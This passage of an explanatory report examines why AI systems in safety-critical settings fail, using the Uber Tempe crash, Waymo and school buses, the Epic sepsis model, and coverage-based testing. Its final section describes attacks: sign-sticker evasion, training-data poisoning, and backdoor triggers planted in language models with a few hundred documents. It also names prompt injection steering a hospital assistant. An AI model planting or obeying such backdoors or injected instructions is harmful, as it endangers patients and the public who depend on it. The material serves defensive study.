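A system can also fail when conditions that are each familiar from its training data occur in a combination the data lacks. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians at junctions by day, 4% at junctions by night and 3% at mid-block by day. Adding the effects of darkness and location gives an estimate of 5% for mid-block by night, but the true figure could be 40%. Junctions often have street lamps and the mid-block data was collected in daylight, so the data may contain hardly any pedestrians who are really hard to see.

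Rare groups can do badly even when the data include them, because training minimises an average. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the examples. An adjustment that raises the error rate by 10 percentage points for this group and lowers it by 0.3 points for everyone else changes the overall error rate by

$$0.02 \times 10 - 0.98 \times 0.3 \approx -0.09 \text{ points}$$

Training favours adjustments that reduce the average error, even when they improve predictions for the majority and worsen them for a smaller group. This happens mostly when a model is too small to fit both groups, or when the same feature means different things in each. It can happen even if the dataset is complete and perfectly representative, and adding more data in the same proportions does not change the trade-off.

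Shortcut learning is harder to spot because the model scores well in testing. Suppose a chest X-ray dataset contains 500 images with pneumonia and 500 without. Hospital A supplied 450 of the images with pneumonia and 50 of those without, and hospital B supplied the rest. If each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark in the corner of the image, a model that uses only the mark classifies 900 of the 1,000 images correctly. It also scores about 90% on a test set from the same pool, but at a third hospital it does no better than chance. Pairwise coverage is still 100%, because all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis appear in the data.

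Developers specify the classes before annotators label any images, and sometimes they leave one out. If they provide "pedestrian" and "cyclist" but no class for a person pushing a bicycle, annotators have to choose between the two and may choose differently. Collecting more images of people pushing bicycles then adds more inconsistent labels.

Finally, conditions drift after release. If $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct answer, their joint distribution is

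$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

A change in the input distribution $P(x)$, such as an unusually rainy autumn, may do little damage if the training data included plenty of rain. A change in $P(y \mid x)$ means that the correct answer for the same input is different, as when a city changes what a road sign requires. A model trained on examples collected before the change learns the wrong behaviour, however complete those examples were.

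A shift in the data can make a model much less useful even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a hospital alarm might catch 80% of patients with a disease and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. If 7% of patients have the disease, about 38% of the alarms are correct. On a ward where only 2% have it, about 14% are correct.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own developmental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

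The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
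| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that "other" objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It therefore did not place her on a collision course until the last row of the table, although she was walking steadily across the road the whole time.

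Part of the problem was that the design specification did not allow for jaywalking, so the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing between junctions. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Lack of exposure to jaywalkers probably does not explain the failure. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators for such encounters.

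Complete training data might have prevented the crash. If the classifier had learned from many examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads, it might have recognised the pedestrian and kept that classification. Uber limited normal automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction even then might have left just enough room to stop, if the computer reacted at once. However, the public record does not show whether Uber's training data lacked such scenes or the classifier failed despite being trained on them.

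Uber could also have avoided the bad predictions without any new images by keeping an object's past positions when its classification changed. After the crash, it made that change, had the software account for jaywalking, and revised the braking rules. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Since that version combined several changes, the simulation cannot show how much the improved classification contributed.

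The remaining protections failed for reasons unrelated to data. Once the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

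The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Sensor limits seem to have been a minor factor at most, since radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and the system reported no sensor failure, although the forward cameras showed her only about two seconds before impact.

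### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In 2025, school districts in Atlanta and Austin reported that Waymo's driverless taxis were passing buses displaying these signals.

Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The cars had long been able to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

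Here the software changed after release, while the buses and the law stayed the same. The recall notice describes a conflict between two rules, and the fix changed which one took priority. More training images of school buses would not obviously have resolved that conflict. Replaying recorded bus stops with the new software might have exposed it before release, if the recordings were long enough to include the car starting to move again. A lack of such recordings would be a gap in the test data, but the notice does not specify what Waymo tested before the August release.

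Waymo's explanation cannot account for every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six passes in Atlanta beginning in May, months before the August release. Austin's cases go back to the first week of classes in August, but Waymo did not broadly deploy the release until mid-September. Some other fault must have caused the earliest passes, and the public record does not identify it.

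Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the Austin total to 24. A local police official said that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Drivers may learn from a fine, but a fault in Waymo's software can recur in any car that runs it until engineers find the cause.

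Waymo also collected more data in early December, when the Austin district lent it seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for a four-hour session with two of its cars. The company said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers suspected a problem with recognising the signals. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. These violations are weak evidence of whether the data were useful, because Waymo has not said when, or whether, it installed software based on them in its cars.

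The January case had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Better training data might have made the question unnecessary, but the car stayed stopped until the assistant gave the wrong answer, so the human check that should protect against gaps in the data failed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

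In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging if the cars have met stopped buses as often as before, but the claim comes from the company and covers only citations, which are issued only if somebody records the violation. It also does not show whether new data, new rules or better remote assistance caused any improvement.

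### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built a model to warn clinicians about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Epic developed the model using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

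*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

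Distribution shift may have contributed to the lower accuracy, since the hospital and the years were both new to the model, and hospitals differ in their patients, the tests they order and how quickly staff record the results. But Epic and the researchers also disagreed about which cases counted as sepsis. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong given its definition.

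Hospitals use billing codes to charge for treatment. The codes can record that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, and an early warning depends on that timing. Even complete data would probably not have been enough with labels like these. The study did not separate the effect of the labels from that of the new hospital. One way would be to score the same predictions against both definitions, at Michigan and at the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

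Epic later revised the model. Ross (2022) reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company was changing the input variables and its definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Epic seems to have taken both explanations seriously, since the new definition addresses the labels and local training addresses the difference between hospitals. The 0.63 result applies only to the earlier version.

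### Chest X-rays and patient groups

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared board-certified radiologists with models that can detect diseases in chest X-rays without training on explicit disease labels, using five datasets from around the world. The models consistently missed disease more often in patients from marginalised groups, and more often still in subgroups such as Black women.

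This could result from a shortage of examples, through the outvoting described above, or from a shortcut. The researchers found that the models' internal representations contained substantial demographic information. If clinicians had under-recorded a disease in women, a model could use signs of a patient's sex to lower its estimates for women. Adding more women's records to the training data would then reinforce the error, because those records would have the same omissions.

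Researchers cannot tell from underdiagnosis rates alone whether a model underdiagnoses some groups because it was trained on too few of their patients or because the original records missed disease more often in those groups. They could retrain the model with equal numbers of patients from each group, leaving the clinical records unchanged, and measure the rates again. If the gap between groups closed, scarcity would be the likely cause. If it remained, radiologists would need to re-examine a sample of the training images from each group to check for missed disease.

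## Whether covering the operating conditions makes a model safe

Suppose engineers have collected data for every condition in a system's operational design domain (ODD), and the model does well on all of it. They will want to conclude that the model is safe to use. The conclusion follows if four premises hold:

1. The ODD includes every condition that affects how well the model works.
2. The data cover the ODD.
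3. A model that does well on examples of a condition does well throughout that condition.
4. Operators use the system only inside the ODD.

The argument is valid if "well" means well enough to be safe, so any doubt must be about its premises. All four premises are easier to defend for a narrow system, such as aircraft collision avoidance, than for a camera on a street.

### Listing the conditions that matter

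A list of operating conditions is most likely to be complete when a model has few inputs. The VerticalCAS collision-avoidance system receives five numbers, so the ranges of those numbers cover every input it can receive. Kaakai and colleagues take a similar approach to aircraft products in general, starting from the data a model can encounter in operation. Developers of self-driving cars start from scenarios instead.

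Most learned models have no such short list. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, point out that developers often leave the requirements implicit in the training data and may not know in advance which conditions affect the system. Many developers hope that a large enough dataset will contain all the relevant conditions. Even identifying the conditions present in a given image can be hard.

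Developers can partly answer this objection by experiment. Lanus, Freeman and others at Virginia Tech, an American university, tested which recorded conditions matter to a model that finds aircraft in satellite images. For each combination of conditions, they built a training set without it, trained a model from scratch, and compared its results on test images with and without that combination. They kept the size of the training set, the settings and the architecture the same throughout. Slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) give the resulting p-values, which are the probabilities of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect:

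| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

Precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the model reports. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, every condition except viewing angle affects at least one of them. With five conditions to test, a threshold of 0.01 is fairer, and only biome and hour of day meet it.

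However, a high p-value is a poor reason to drop a condition from an ODD, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. The method also works only for recorded conditions. If nobody has labelled which images show snow on the runway, the experiment cannot detect an effect of snow.

### How many examples count as coverage

The premise that the data cover the ODD is the easiest to verify, because a computer can check the data against the list once it exists. The premise is often false. For example, the German Aerospace Center's simulations covered under 3% of the relevant cells. But engineers can at least see which cells are empty and fill them.

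It is less clear how many examples a condition needs. Many faults in conventional software are deterministic, so a combination that triggers a fault needs to appear only once in the tests. But a model learns from repeated examples, so a single image of a foggy night among a million may not affect what it learns.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a pilot study, with researchers from NIST, on how often combinations appear in training data. They used an open-source dataset and several classical machine-learning algorithms to examine the effect of skew, where some combinations appear much more often than others. Skew sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. An attribute's importance score in the model did not predict which skews would matter, and adding more data did not necessarily restore the lost performance.

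The pilot shows that a developer can't assume that uniform coverage is best, or that a larger dataset will make up for uneven coverage, but one pilot isn't enough to establish how common these effects are.

If the effect of skew varies as much as the NIST pilot suggests, no single minimum number of examples per condition is likely to suit every model. Europe's aviation regulator and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed something like a minimum in 2023. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, engineers would divide the ODD into subspaces and check that each contains enough examples. But the proposal did not specify how finely to divide the ODD. Its case study combined only two attributes, mission pattern and operating environment, and the result was judged by eye.

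### Early experiments with aircraft and digits

Some theory supports the premise that good results on examples carry over to the rest of a condition. If test examples are a random sample of what the system will meet, accuracy on the test is a good estimate of average accuracy in use. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) proposes certifying learned aerospace models by combining theoretical guarantees about how developers build them with a statistical verifier. But a model can be accurate on average and still perform badly in one condition, so researchers have tested whether coverage predicts where a model fails.

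Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set-difference coverage in a study of models that tell whether a satellite image contains an aircraft. The study compared images from Southern and Northern California, with 21,151 images in one dataset and 10,849 in the other. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by NIST and Virginia Tech researchers, reports that the model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, while the model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger.

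Coverage fits this result better than size does. The smaller, northern set contained 93% of the possible combinations, and the southern set contained 83%. The northern set also contained 98% of the combinations found in the southern set, while the southern set contained only 88% of those found in the northern set. However, this is only one pair of datasets, and any other property in which the northern images happened to be richer would fit the result equally well.

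Cody and colleagues ran a larger test in 2022 with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. They counted a test image as covered if every pair of its four attribute values (digit, loop, ink and autoencoder region) appeared in the training data.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test |
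|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so a gap in coverage was a useful warning. But the results on covered images weaken the argument from coverage. At 90 degrees, the network misclassified 79% of them, although it had 99% accuracy on upright digits.

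All of these images would have counted as uncovered if the list of attributes had included rotation. But to include it, the developers would have had to know in advance that rotation matters.

The last two columns show another difficulty. A developer worried about gaps would measure the share of test pairs missing from the training data, but this share stays between 5% and 10% and hardly follows accuracy. Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on the share of training pairs missing from the test images, which rises steadily as accuracy falls. This second share may help an operator notice that new data look different, but it does not measure whether the training data cover the conditions of use.

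Cody and colleagues also tried using coverage to choose training data. They trained one network on 9,000 images rotated by 15 degrees, and another on 12,000 images split equally between rotations of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both were 99% accurate at 15 degrees. On images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first was about 73% accurate overall and the second about 85%. The comparison was uneven because the second network had a third more images and had already trained on one of the three test angles.

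Filling gaps directly worked less well. Further training the upright-digit network on uncovered rotated images alone did not improve its accuracy, and mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample made the results worse. Sampling more broadly, from every region that contained an uncovered image, did help. In the aircraft task, however, a follow-up study found that adding a few images chosen to fill gaps worked better than adding the same number chosen at random.

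### Six more datasets

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, cite earlier work showing that the usefulness of coverage measures is "highly dataset-dependent". They looked for a way to reduce this dependence, using six public datasets on wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale.

They randomly split each dataset ten times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained three standard classifiers on each split. They then compared the training data with two groups of test examples, those a classifier got right and those it got wrong. If coverage predicts errors, the misclassified examples should differ more from the training data. This was true in nearly every case, but the size of the gap depended mainly on the dataset.

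Cody and Freeman then repeated the comparison after metric learning, a technique that transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. It improved results in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no difference in five and worsened them in three, all with the rice data. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the researchers fitted the transformations to all the data, including the labels of the test examples, and reported the best of three methods each time.

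The sizes of the groups seem to be a more basic problem. The study counted how many training combinations were missing from each group, and a smaller group will lack more of them. With the wine data, a classifier with 85% accuracy gets about 31 of 36 test wines right and five wrong. Five wines can't contain nearly as many combinations as 31, so the misclassified group would look less like the training data even if the errors were random.

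The paper describes no correction for the difference in size between the correctly and incorrectly classified groups. The effect was nearly absent in only one case, a classifier that got 48% of the yeast examples right, which made the two groups about equal in size. One would expect this if group size explained much of the effect.

### Recent tests on vision models

Developers cannot collect every combination, so they rely on models to handle new pairings of familiar conditions, which researchers call compositional generalisation.

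Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the share of combinations covered. They found that diversity improved performance on unseen combinations, but a larger dataset alone did not. Models trained on more combinations represented each concept as a separate component that adds to the others. They also prove that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from few combinations. The pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP did better than chance but imperfectly, so they probably have this structure only in part.

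*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in image generators. The study used 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training images and, at each size, varied how many combinations of attributes, such as colour and shape, the images covered. Covering more combinations helped more than adding images of the same ones. Each individual attribute value appeared in training, so the tests involved new combinations of familiar values.

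These results are a good reason to collect varied combinations, but a coverage figure isn't enough to infer performance, because the model's design matters too. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and found general-purpose designs poorly suited to unseen combinations. Their own design, which builds in some separation between attributes, improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. Two models with identical training data, and therefore identical coverage, can differ considerably in how well they handle combinations missing from that data.

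How well coverage works for choosing training data can also depend on how much of the data is kept. *A budget-dependent crossover between coverage- and response-based training-set selection* (2026) tested this in materials science, on models that predict the forces between atoms. With only 1% or 5% of the data, choosing examples for coverage came closer to the results of training on everything than choosing them by a score based on model responses. With 20%, the response-based method gave force errors 0.46% to 5.89% lower than coverage did. It is an open question whether pedestrian detectors or medical models have a similar crossover.

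### The dispute over neuron coverage

Some researchers instead measured coverage inside the network. Tools such as DeepXplore, DeepGauge and DeepCT, published between 2017 and 2019, measured which internal units, or combinations of units, a test set activated. The researchers hoped that a test set with high neuron coverage would expose more errors.

Li, Ma and colleagues argued in 2019 that nearly all the possible combinations belong to adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to fool the model, rather than natural ones. A tester who pursues high coverage may therefore learn little about ordinary use. In initial experiments with natural inputs, Li, Ma and colleagues also found no correlation between a test set's neuron coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified. Cody and colleagues report both objections and try to rebut them.

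Cody and colleagues reply that set-difference coverage compares two real datasets, so it involves no artificial combinations, and that their digit results disprove the claim of no correlation. They treat coverage of the data as coverage of the network's input layer. That seems hard to justify, since the input layer receives 784 pixel values and their coverage measure uses four attributes.

The two sides measured different things, and both findings can be true. Cody and colleagues accept that the criticism may hold for DeepGauge and DeepCT. A neuron-coverage percentage should therefore carry little weight in an assurance case unless the developers show that, for their own model, test sets with higher coverage find more errors.

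### How many passed tests a condition needs

Even if coverage predicts performance, the number of tests limits what anyone can claim about a single condition. Suppose a model fails in a fraction $p$ of the situations within one cell, meaning one combination of conditions. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes $n$ of them in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that $n$ passes cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

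$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one passed test, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 95% at 95% confidence, because a model that fails 19 times out of 20 still has a 5% chance of passing a single test.

Applied to the 76,416 cells that Stefani and colleagues identified for VerticalCAS, the formula gives these totals:

| Passes in each cell | Upper bound on the cell's failure rate | Tests for all cells |
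|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 76,416 |
| 10 | 26% | 764,160 |
| 59 | 5% | 4.5 million |
| 299 | 1% | 22.8 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 229 million |

For a model with five numerical inputs, 22.8 million simulated tests are feasible, about 12 times the number of rows the DLR team already had. For a camera-based system, somebody has to film or render a scene for each test, and there are usually far more cells.

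The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately. Among cells with a true failure rate just above 1%, about one in 20 would still pass all 299 tests. To be 95% confident about every cell at once, engineers would need 1,417 passes in each, or about 108 million in total. Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high. Testers would need about 300 million passes in a row for the detector that Wiesbrock imagines, which may miss no more than one person in 100 million.

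All of this assumes that the tests are independent and that testers draw them from the situations that occur within the cell. Recorded data often violate these assumptions. If 299 rows come from ten simulated encounters, and the rows within an encounter nearly always pass or fail together, they provide about as much evidence as ten independent tests. The bound is then 26% instead of 1%.

If engineers can show that groups of ten neighbouring cells have the same failure rate, they can pool the tests and need about 2.3 million instead of 22.8 million. Symmetry might also halve the total, since an aircraft approaching from above mirrors one approaching from below, but only if the network treats the two alike, which a learned model does not necessarily do.

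Developers could justify pooling across combinations if they could show that their own model has the separable structure that Uselis and colleagues describe. Formal methods avoid the problem because they can prove a property for a whole region of inputs without sampling, but Stefani and colleagues note that these methods are often difficult to apply to large networks.

### Faults that a test does not reveal

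A test can run in the condition where a fault lies and still pass. Kuhn and colleagues note that, in conventional software, executing a faulty statement does not guarantee that testers will discover the fault. In a 1990s model cited by Stefani and colleagues, a test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty code, the execution puts the program into a wrong internal state, and that state reaches an observable output.

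Suppose a braking program uses a friction value of 0.7 for wet roads when the right value is 0.4. A test on a wet road at 10 mph executes the faulty line, and the program calculates a stopping distance of 1.5 metres instead of 2.5. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the program is still correct not to brake yet. A test at 40 mph also counts as "wet road", but the program calculates 23 metres when the car needs 41, and the car hits the obstacle.

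A learned model has no single faulty line, but it can also pass a test despite a fault. Each VerticalCAS cell spans about 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time. The network might give the wrong advice in only one corner of a cell, so a test in the middle would pass. In a car, a detector might miss a pedestrian for one frame while the tracking software fills the gap, so a test of the whole car would pass.

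Stefani and colleagues suggest adding fault injection or mutation analysis to measure how sensitive the tests are. In these methods, engineers deliberately introduce faults and count how many the tests catch. Smaller cells also help, but they require many more tests.

### Staying inside the ODD

Operators can enforce some boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD). An airline can forbid takeoffs outside an approved altitude range, and a runtime monitor can trigger a fallback when inputs look unfamiliar. For a narrow system with measurable limits, the assumption that it will be used only inside its ODD can be quite reliable.

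Covering the operating conditions conflicts, though, with a common motive for using AI. Lanus and Freeman write that a primary reason to choose AI over programmed logic is that it can adapt to conditions nobody encountered before deployment. They add that developers resist defining boundaries for systems meant for an open world. Those conditions can also change after the system is approved.

Operators can partly address this by comparing coverage again before each new use. Lanus, Lee and Freeman give the example of a model trained in a desert that somebody wants to use in the Arctic. Depending on the gaps, the operator could deploy the model, have people supervise it in the uncovered conditions, collect more data, or pick another model. But the comparison uses only recorded attributes, so if the new place differs in a way that nobody listed, the system will appear to be inside its ODD.

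### Claims that coverage can support

Suppose engineers did everything that Stefani and colleagues ask for, ran one independent simulated encounter in each of the 76,416 cells, and confirmed that the advice was right every time. Together, these results would limit the average failure rate much more tightly than the 95% bound for a single cell. The chance of passing every test is the product of the chances of passing in each cell, and it falls below 5% once the cells' failure rates add up to about 3. The average failure rate across the cells is therefore at most about 3 in 76,416, or 0.004%, at 95% confidence.

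That average gives every cell equal weight, but real encounters are not spread evenly across cells. One cell could have a failure rate close to 95%. If 1% of real encounters fell into that cell, the overall failure rate in use could be nearly 1%, about 240 times the average. Representative tests are therefore needed to support a claim about the failure rate in use. Supporting a claim about every cell requires hundreds of tests in each, or a good argument for pooling results across cells.

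Coverage gives clearer guidance about empty cells. The digit network was still 81% accurate on uncovered images at 15 degrees, so a model will not necessarily fail in an empty cell. But test results from other cells support a claim about an empty one only if there is reason to think the model behaves similarly there. Otherwise, engineers have to test the empty cell, prove the claim by other means, or remove the cell from the ODD.

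## How attacks reach AI in safety-critical systems

Test results estimate how often a system fails when conditions arise naturally, but an attacker can choose the conditions. Suppose a collision-avoidance model gives wrong advice in only one of its 76,416 cells. Ordinary traffic may rarely reach that cell, but an attacker who can influence the encounter can cause it to be reached on purpose.

Attacks on AI systems can be grouped by what the attacker can reach. The first four classes below broadly follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST catalogue of attacks, and the fifth predates machine learning.

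| What the attacker reaches | Class | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Evasion | A car does not register a stop sign with a sticker on it |
| Training data | Poisoning | An X-ray model misses pneumonia in one group of patients |
| Model files and software libraries | Supply chain | Many plants install a gas-leak model with the same planted fault |
| Text that a language model reads | Prompt injection | A hospital assistant recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient |
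| The network or device that hosts the model | Conventional intrusion | A shutdown system receives false readings during a leak |

An attacker can combine different kinds of attack. For example, someone who breaks into a hospital network might then alter the images that the hospital uses to train AI.

### Evasion: changing what the sensors receive

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. This works because a model combines so many input values that changes to individual pixels, each too small for a person to notice, can add up to a large change in the output. Training does little to prevent this because the dataset contains hardly any images altered this way.

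*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes evasion, which is deliberate, from natural distribution shift, such as when images look different after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine.

An attacker can target a car from outside by putting a sticker on a road sign. In a factory, a pattern on someone's clothing might hide that person from the camera that monitors the area around a robot. Attacking a hospital scanner this way is harder because the attacker would usually need access to the hospital's network to alter the image file.

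Many laboratory studies have fooled models that recognise traffic signs, but few have tested cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four commercial car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers to fool publicly available AI models and then tested them on the cars.

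They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack method, publicly available model and car. The attack had no effect in 28 of them, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks don't seem to explain the difference, because in the original laboratory set-ups the team's versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, about as often as the originals or more often.

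Success rates differed greatly between cars. The average of 6.67% equals two out of 30, so the two successful combinations must have worked every time, and the team does report 100% success against certain functions. For one of these, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. Laboratory results therefore overstated the danger to most of the cars and understated it for at least one.

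Wang and colleagues suggest that a kind of memory protects the cars. Once a commercial system detects a sign, it remembers the sign and its position until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack works 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign in only

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

of approaches. Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker tries to make the car see a sign that does not exist, because a single false detection is enough. An attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment would then succeed in about 88% of approaches. In practice, neighbouring moments are not independent, which makes hiding a sign easier than this calculation suggests and faking one harder.

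When the team recalculated earlier results to account for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew everything about the model. The tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks, so they didn't measure how well the cars resist fake signs.

### Poisoning: changing what the model learns

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. It works because the training algorithm fits the model to whatever examples it receives and cannot distinguish falsified examples from genuine ones. The contractor who supplies sensor recordings for the gas-shutdown system could label some leaks as normal, and the model would learn to ignore leaks of that kind.

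Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a visual mark. Other poisoning has no trigger and makes the model give false information to anyone who asks about the targeted subject.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack of the second kind by adding AI-generated medical misinformation to The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

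NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, adds that popular benchmarks for medical language models also failed to detect the poisoning. This is worrying for hospitals, which might rely on benchmark scores when choosing a model. It is unclear from the summary whether the 4.8% increase in harmful answers is relative or in percentage points. If 20% of answers were harmful before the attack, the rate would rise to about 21% in the first case and about 25% in the second.

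The share of poisoned data may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents has less effect in a larger dataset. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter in the standard set-up. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset, and these taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

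To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50:

| Poisoned documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | No successful attack |
| 250 | Success at every model size |
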